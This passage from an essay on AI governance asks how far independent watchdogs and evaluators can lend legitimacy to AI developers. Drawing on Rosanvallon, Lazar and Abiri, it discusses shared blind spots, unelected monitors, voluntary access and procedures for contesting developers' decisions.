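An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared blind spot could matter. Suppose ten watchdogs examine a model and each misses any given fault half the time. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the fault lies in a blind spot they all share, and that they otherwise miss faults independently. The chance that all ten miss it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^10, or about 20.1 percent.

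More watchdogs would barely help. A hundred of them would still miss about 20 percent of faults, because the extra ninety share the blind spot. Three watchdogs with no common blind spot would all miss a fault only 12.5 percent of the time, so they would do better than any number of watchdogs who had one. (The shared blind spot also makes each watchdog worse on its own, since it now misses 60 percent of faults. But if each were good enough elsewhere to bring that back down to 50, the ten together would still miss about 20 percent.)

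The real figure could be much higher or lower than 20 percent. A developer could try to measure it by planting faults in a test model and counting how many the watchdogs find. But someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so the method would work worst for the kinds of faults that everyone overlooks.

Rosanvallon recommends an outside supervisor for banks that share a view of the market. Such a supervisor would help here only if it got its ideas about AI from somewhere else.

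The best reply to the objection is therefore to look for different kinds of watchdogs instead of more of them. A trade union, a mosque, a disability charity and a laboratory that writes its tests without using a model are likely to miss different things. Monitoring also remains fairly reliable for faults that hardly depend on the watchdog's values, such as a model giving the wrong date for an election or breaking a clear rule its developer has published. It is least reliable for values that almost everyone has absorbed from the models, which is also where public authorship is most compromised.

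### Who elected the watchdogs?

Nobody elected METR or the Future of Life Institute, but their defenders can point out that nobody elected OpenAI either, and that a watchdog claims much less authority. OpenAI decides how a model will answer millions of people, while an evaluator publishes a finding that readers are free to ignore. Checking a figure requires less of a mandate than making a rule, as with Oxfam's work on Ghanaian health insurance.

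This is a good defence of the watchdogs but not of the company, because adding a watchdog without a mandate to a company without one does not produce a mandate. The defence also gets weaker as the monitoring becomes more effective. Suppose three safety groups gained enough influence to make a developer withdraw any feature they disliked. Users who wanted the feature could fairly ask who had chosen these groups and why their priorities counted for more. The argument from monitoring requires watchdogs that can challenge developers effectively, but watchdogs with that much influence would need a mandate themselves.

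Involving more people through meetings would probably make the critics more varied, which would help with blind spots, but it can't make them representative, since most people affected by AI have neither the time nor a reason to attend. Tech Policy Press' *Civil Society the Necessary Counterpower in AI Governance* describes one such meeting, a symposium hosted by a hub at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Nearly 300 academics, civil-society experts and activists shared examples of public participation in developing and evaluating AI.

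Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, presents five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, and he thinks the demand is poorly justified. If he is right, small membership does not count against watchdogs. But his objections to mass participation do not support monitoring, and someone who accepts them still has to explain where the developer's authority comes from.

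A better solution is to separate the people who complain from the people who decide, as Pettit does. A watchdog would bring its evidence to a court or regulator that the public has some part in appointing, which would then rule on it. Abiri calls this a "credible second look". He wants an impartial review by a set date, with an explanation and a real remedy if the complaint succeeds. Watchdogs could then be as partisan as they liked, because they would not make the final decision. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) also raise the question of how the public can contest the decisions of the small group of companies competing to build general-purpose models. At present, these companies mostly make the final decision on complaints themselves.

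### Access as a favour

METR's employees have desks at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that grants such access can usually withdraw it. According to an essay published by Publix, big technology companies "routinely gatekeep actual decision power" over AI.

There are three replies. The weakest is that a company would look as if it had something to hide if it threw out its evaluators, but this deters it only if customers or officials notice and care. The second is that outsiders can keep testing any model on sale without permission. The third is that a law can make access a right, as the Illinois law will do for some safety records.

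Lazar's account suggests why the legal reply is the only one that helps much with legitimacy. He thinks limits on power restore some equality between those who have it and those who don't, because the powerful must then act by standards set by others. A developer that can end the scrutiny whenever it likes is still acting by its own standards. The public may learn a great deal about the company through voluntary access, and that may be the best available for now, but it doesn't limit the company's power in the way Lazar means.

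Voluntary access may even mislead. Abiri draws on Lauren Edelman's finding that organisations can win deference by displaying policies, training courses and review boards that change little in practice. A programme for visiting evaluators could become another such display. One sign of this would be a company that advertised its evaluators for years but could not name anything it had changed because of them.

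Access also solves only one of the three problems that Lazar thinks make AI systems hard to understand. It removes secrecy, but the systems are also too complex for one person to follow and contain patterns that even experts can't interpret. OpenAI published about 160 pages on GPT-4 when it released the model, but Lazar points out that any particular effect of the model might still come from its training data, later training, or the filters and other software around it. An evaluator with full access might be unable to say why a model favours one party.

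She may not need to, because Lazar asks only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to tell whether those who govern do so legitimately. He thinks explanations of the whole system matter more than explanations of single decisions when the stakes are small for each person but large for society. Without seeing a model's internal workings, a tester could count how it answered ten thousand questions about rival parties, and citizens could learn most of what they need to know about its fairness from the results.

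### Refusals that leave the choice open

Suppose a developer can set a chatbot's warmth anywhere from 1 to 10. Users object to 9 and 10 because the model flatters them, and to 1, 2 and 3 because it is cold. The company still has to choose a setting from 4 to 8, and more protest against the extremes won't help it decide.

This is less of a problem if everyone finds all five remaining settings acceptable, because it then matters little who chooses among them. In that case, the revolts have usefully ruled out the rest. Since Lazar's idea of legitimate power begins with limits on its range, a company that chooses within limits other people have enforced is in a better position than one with no limits.

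On many subjects, though, there is no such middle position. If someone asks for a joke about a religion's founder, some users will object if the model writes it and others if it refuses. A compromise, such as a mild joke with an apology, may annoy both groups. As with the city's three plans for its rubbish, every option can have a majority against it. The objections then cancel out, and the developer does what it prefers and can also call its preference a balance between critics.

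The most promising reply starts from the French juries that kept acquitting defendants until the legislature changed the law. The jurors only refused to convict, but this led to a better rule because a legislature could write one. Abiri's proposals include a public procedure that could play the legislature's role for AI. It would adopt the rules for a model and publish the reasons for them, with fixed dates for amendment. Anyone could petition for a change, and the responsible body would have to respond. Repeated complaints about jokes could then lead to a debate and a decision that people could later revise.

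By that point, however, the public is helping to write the rules, so monitoring is helping to bring about public authorship rather than making up for its absence. Without such a procedure, watchdogs can help to justify the limits on a developer's choice, but not the choice it makes within those limits.

### What monitoring could supply

The conclusion of the four premises refers only to "some legitimacy". Rosanvallon's three kinds of legitimacy, together with trust, allow a more exact conclusion. The table applies his categories to AI developers, which he never did.

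| | What monitoring could give a developer | Conditions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Social-procedural legitimacy | None directly; evidence for elected bodies that might license it | Access by right; lawmakers with the power to punish |
| Legitimacy through impartiality | None for its own choices; some for outside rulings it must obey | Independence; power to enforce the ruling |
| Substantial legitimacy | Evidence that its models serve values everyone can recognise | Variety of standards; enough access to check |
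| Trust | Reasons to expect good conduct, if its record is good | Independence, access, variety and power to punish |

Monitoring can't directly supply social-procedural legitimacy, because inspection, however extensive, isn't a vote. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls public oversight of private AI systems essential for promoting democratic legitimacy, but that doesn't make it sufficient.

A developer is always a party to disputes about its own models, so it can't become impartial by inviting impartial people in, but it can accept their decisions. If an independent tribunal ruled that a model had broken a published rule on political fairness, and the company had to correct the model, the ruling would have the legitimacy that comes from impartiality, though the rule would not if the company had written it alone. The tribunal's members would also need to be independent of the company's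 rivals, who have their own reasons for wanting a harsh verdict.

Watchdogs supply evidence for substantial legitimacy, but the legitimacy itself comes from the values the evidence is about. If testers with very different outlooks all find that a model doesn't deceive its users, the developer has a fairly good claim to be serving a value everyone can recognise. The same finding from five testers with similar views would be weaker evidence, for the reason given in the blind-spot calculation. No group of testers could settle whether a model should write a joke about a religion, because no answer serves a value that everyone shares in the same way.

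Monitoring can contribute most to trust. Rosanvallon quotes Georg Simmel's remark that a person who knows everything doesn't need to trust, while one who knows nothing cannot reasonably do so. Most people know almost nothing about how a developer trains its models. Independent reports could help them guess how it will behave, and so could a credible threat of punishment, which would give the company a reason to keep behaving well. If the reports are unfavorable, people ought to trust the company less. Abiri notes that disclosure can also reduce trust when it exposes failings and offers no way to fix them, much as the corruption flyers in Mexico discouraged voters who had nobody better to choose.

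A developer could earn a good deal of trust in this way without gaining any more right to decide its models' values, just as the general who seized the town hall gained no right to govern by being honest.

The four conditions are also hard to meet together. A company may show its secrets to six evaluators, but it won't show them to forty groups with conflicting views, since any group could leak them. The watchdogs with the best access will therefore tend to be few, technically trained and acceptable to the company, so they probably share more blind spots than most groups do. A regulator with the power to punish can demand access, but that power gives the company more reason to lobby for a friendly regulator.

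One partial solution is to separate collecting evidence from judging it. The few evaluators inside the company could publish large samples of a model's answers, with personal details and trade secrets removed. A union, a church or a group of teenagers could then read them and object to things the evaluators had not thought worth reporting.
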